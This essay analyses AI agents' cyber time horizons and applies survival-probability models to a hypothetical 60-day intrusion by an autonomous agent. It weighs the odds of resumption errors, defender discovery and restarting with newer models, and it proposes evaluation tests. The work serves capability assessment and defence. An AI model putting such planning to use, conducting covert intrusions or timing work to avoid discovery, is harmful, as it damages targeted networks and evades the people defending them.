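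AISI measures security skills more directly in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, using self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time. Under these rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

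In February 2026, AISI estimated that this cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt.

The longest task was 12 hours, so the tests were too short to show where these models start to fail. The results for long tasks also rest on only six examples and few human timings. AISI's figures are good evidence that the security horizon has passed several hours, but they don't give a number to compare with METR's 27.

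### A constant chance of failure

Estimating an agent's chances on a task much longer or shorter than its horizon requires a rule for how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human working time.

Suppose a task has n equal steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability s. The whole task then succeeds with probability sⁿ. A task twice as long has twice as many steps, so its success rate is the square of the original. If T is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, the rule becomes

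P = 2^(−T/h)

An agent with a 27-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task and a 25% chance of completing a 54-hour one. Its chance of failing in any given hour is about 2.5%, whether it has just started or has been working for days. It would have an 80% chance of success only on tasks of up to 8.7 hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes.

The model has one adjustable number and fitted METR's data on 170 tasks roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction given the noise in the data.

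Other evidence suggests that the failure rate isn't constant. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, where the model predicts about three times. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord changed his mind after another researcher fitted a more flexible rule:

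P = 2^(−(T/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the original model. The failure rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models. For people, k was about 0.37, so their success declines more slowly than the models' on very long tasks.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) disputes the conclusion that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose an agent never fails at half of all tasks and has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of the other half. In the first hour, 25% of its runs fail. Two-thirds of the surviving runs are on tasks it never fails, so only about 17% fail in the second hour. The failure rate falls even though the agent's hourly chance of failing at each task stays the same. GPT-5 has always solved some tasks and never solved others, which suggests that such a mixture is realistic.

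Zhao therefore compared repeated runs of the same task. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, these runs suggested that the failure rate rises during a task. In the second release, nine of the ten strongest models gave the same result in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed completing. These results depend on assumptions that the data can't verify. An apparent rise could also mean that the time people take understates how hard long tasks are for AI.

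*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives another reason not to treat hours as an even measure of difficulty. In its analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a 30-minute horizon to five hours is therefore much harder than going from three minutes to 30.

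### A 60-day intrusion

A hypothetical intrusion lasts 60 days, with 30 hours of active time split into 12 sessions of two and a half hours each. The agent carrying it out has a time horizon of 27 hours and a constant failure rate.

| What has to go right | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Every clock hour | 2^(−1,440/27) | Almost zero |
| Every office hour | 2^(−320/27) | 0.03% |
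| Every active hour | 2^(−30/27) | 46% |
| Every active hour and 11 resumptions | 46% × 0.97¹¹ | 33% |
| The same, with no discovery for 60 days | 33% × 0.99⁶⁰ | 18% |

The 320 office hours are eight 40-hour weeks. Counting all 43 or so working days in the period would give 344 hours and roughly halve the chance, to 0.015%. The first three rows have the same agent and intrusion, so the chance rises from practically zero to nearly even only because of the choice of hours.

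The last two rows add the risks of waiting, assuming a 97% chance that the agent resumes correctly after each break and a 1% chance each day that the defenders discover the intrusion. The discovery rate implies a median of 69 days before discovery, which is between Mandiant's median dwell times of 14 days for all cases and 122 days for espionage.

The risk of losing coherence while working depends on active hours, the risk of faulty resumption on the number of breaks, and the risk of discovery on calendar days. If the agent did the same 30 hours of work in one run, it would never have to resume and the defenders would have little more than a day to find it, so its chance of success would be about 46% instead of 18%.

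The risks can also be converted into hours of work. Under Ord's rule, one resumption with a 97% chance of success reduces the chance of completing the intrusion as much as 1.2 extra hours of work would, and one day of exposure reduces it as much as 0.4 hours would. The whole intrusion is then as hard to complete as an uninterrupted task of about 67 hours. Excluding the risk of discovery, which has little to do with coherence, the figure is 43 hours. Both figures are above the 30 hours of active time but far below the 320 office hours.

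Multiplying the chances assumes that the risks are independent, which they probably aren't. An agent that resumes with mistaken beliefs about the network is likely to make more mistakes, and defenders may notice them.

### Changing the assumptions

The shape of the success curve makes little difference at 30 hours, because that is close to the horizon. A constant failure rate gives a 46% chance of success, and a falling failure rate with k = 0.6 gives 48%. At 320 hours, the constant rate gives 0.03% and the falling rate gives 4.7%. METR's type of curve gives 12% at 320 hours if its slope is 0.8, which makes the 50% horizon nearly six times the 80% horizon. Any estimate for 320-hour tasks therefore depends on knowing which curve is right.

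The other inputs make more of a difference. Each row below changes only one of them:

| Change | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No change | 18% |
| Horizon of 12 hours | 7% |
| Horizon of 62 hours | 28% |
| 10 hours of active time | 30% |
| 109 hours of active time | 2% |
| 90% chance of resuming correctly each time | 8% |
| 99% chance of resuming correctly each time | 23% |
| 60 half-hour sessions instead of 12 longer ones | 4% |
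| 0.57% daily chance of discovery (median of 122 days) | 24% |
| 4.8% daily chance of discovery (median of 14 days) | 2% |

The two horizons follow from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which found that a systematic error in METR's human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 10 and 109 hours are the ends of the range estimated for the attack on Ireland's health service. The last row is probably too pessimistic for a hidden intruder, since Mandiant's 14-day median includes cases that the attackers themselves announced.

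Even an agent that never failed during its active hours would succeed only 39% of the time, because it could still be discovered or fail when resuming its work. Longer time horizons alone therefore can't make this intrusion likely to succeed. But a model with a longer horizon would probably also be better at resuming its work.

Breaks could even help an agent, depending on how its failure rate changes during a task. Suppose that each restart returns the failure rate to its starting level, and leave out the separate risks of faulty resumption and discovery:

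| Failure rate during a task | One 30-hour run | 12 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 48% | 14% |
| Stays constant (k = 1) | 46% | 46% |
| Rises (k = 1.5) | 44% | 79% |

If the rate falls because the agent comes to understand the network, a restart that loses this understanding sets the agent back. If the rate rises because errors and confusion build up, restarting from good notes helps. The value of 0.6 comes from the analysis that changed Ord's mind, and 1.5 is roughly the middle estimate in Zhao's main analysis of METR's second release. We can't tell from the data which is closer to the truth, so we can't assume that waiting makes the work itself harder.

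### Applying the formula to people

Human intruders provide a rough check on Ord's rule. The people METR hired succeeded about half the time on tasks of around 1.5 hours. If that were their horizon and their failure rate were constant, they would complete 30 hours of work about once in a million attempts. People do complete intrusions of that size, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong for them.

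Part of the explanation may be that failed intrusions seldom become known. Intruders also work in teams, while METR's testers faced unfamiliar tasks and were told to finish as quickly as possible. But the rule fails for people even on METR's tasks. It predicts about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but Ord points out that people's success rate was still above 20%. He suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, although the difference could also come from mixing people of different ability.

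Recovery from mistakes could matter just as much for an agent. In the 60-day case, each session of two and a half hours has a 94% chance of success. If the agent noticed every failed session and could repeat it once, its chance of completing all 12 sessions would rise from 46% to 95%. This assumes the second attempt is independent of the first, which is doubtful when agents fail at some tasks every time. It also assumes the failed attempt did no lasting harm.

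### From software tasks to defended networks

A failed attempt usually does no lasting harm in a software test, but in a defended network it may lead to a locked account or an investigation. A model with the same skills could therefore have a horizon much shorter than 27 hours in such a network.

METR's tasks are also tidier than an intrusion, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Ord notes that METR's original tasks involved no other agents and set only loose limits on resources, whereas an intruder has to deal with defenders and may have a limited number of attempts. Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to search for the relevant information, and both conditions are typical of an unfamiliar network. However, that finding is from early 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since.

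Results from ordinary workplaces suggest that messy conditions could greatly reduce agents' performance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines coding agents' performance in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen, the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, which implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours. An agent with a three-hour horizon would have a 0.1% chance of completing 30 hours of active work, even before accounting for the risks of waiting.

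The writer Ramez Naam thinks such results refute forecasts based on METR's horizons. At 80% success, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts benchmark-based horizons at 33 times the one measured inside OpenAI and 41 times Google's. But Naam derived the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability rather than METR's direct measurements, so the exact ratios are less reliable than the direction of the difference. Similarly, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models that the research organisation Epoch AI tried on its own work met its standard for employees.

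This problem may affect security work less than research. It is easy to check whether a password works or whether the agent controls a machine, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardest range. METR compares its horizons to what a newcomer without background knowledge could do, and a common complaint about its tasks is that most jobs depend on knowing the organisation. That complaint applies less to intrusions, because an intruder also starts as a newcomer.

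None of these results comes from a network with people defending it. AISI acknowledges that its evidence doesn't show how these skills translate to defended systems, and it is adding active defences to its tests. Until those tests produce results, any horizon from three hours to several dozen hours seems reasonable for a real network. In the 60-day case, the low end of that range means near-certain failure and the high end means a fair chance of success.

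### Tests that stop and restart an agent

The 97% chance of resuming correctly may be the least certain number in the 60-day calculation. In METR's tests, an agent works on a task until it finishes or reaches a limit, so the published horizons describe work without long breaks. AISI's runs with compaction come closer to testing this, but their breaks are in the model's record, not in calendar time. The Chinese group's campaign and RAND's test show that agents can resume work, but not how often they resume it incorrectly.

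A better model could also become available during a break of several weeks. If the best available horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by almost half in 60 days, from 27 hours to about 39. An attacker could therefore benefit from waiting and restarting with the newest model, if it can use the old model's notes. Waiting could also hurt the attacker, since the company that provides the model could close their account during the break.

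A stop-and-restart test on a cyber range could use two ideas from Zhao: running the agent on the same task at several lengths, and introducing errors to see whether it recovers. Testers could put the errors in the agent's notes. Comparing runs with and without these errors would separate the harm done by bad notes from the harm done by a changed network.

The main difficulty in measuring the effect of breaks is the number of runs required. If breaks lowered the success rate from 46% to 33%, as in the 60-day case, a tester would need about 210 runs with breaks and 210 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Checking at each restart whether the agent notices what has changed before it relies on its old notes would require less testing. After 99 correct restarts in a row, a tester could be 95% confident that the agent fails at less than 3% of restarts.
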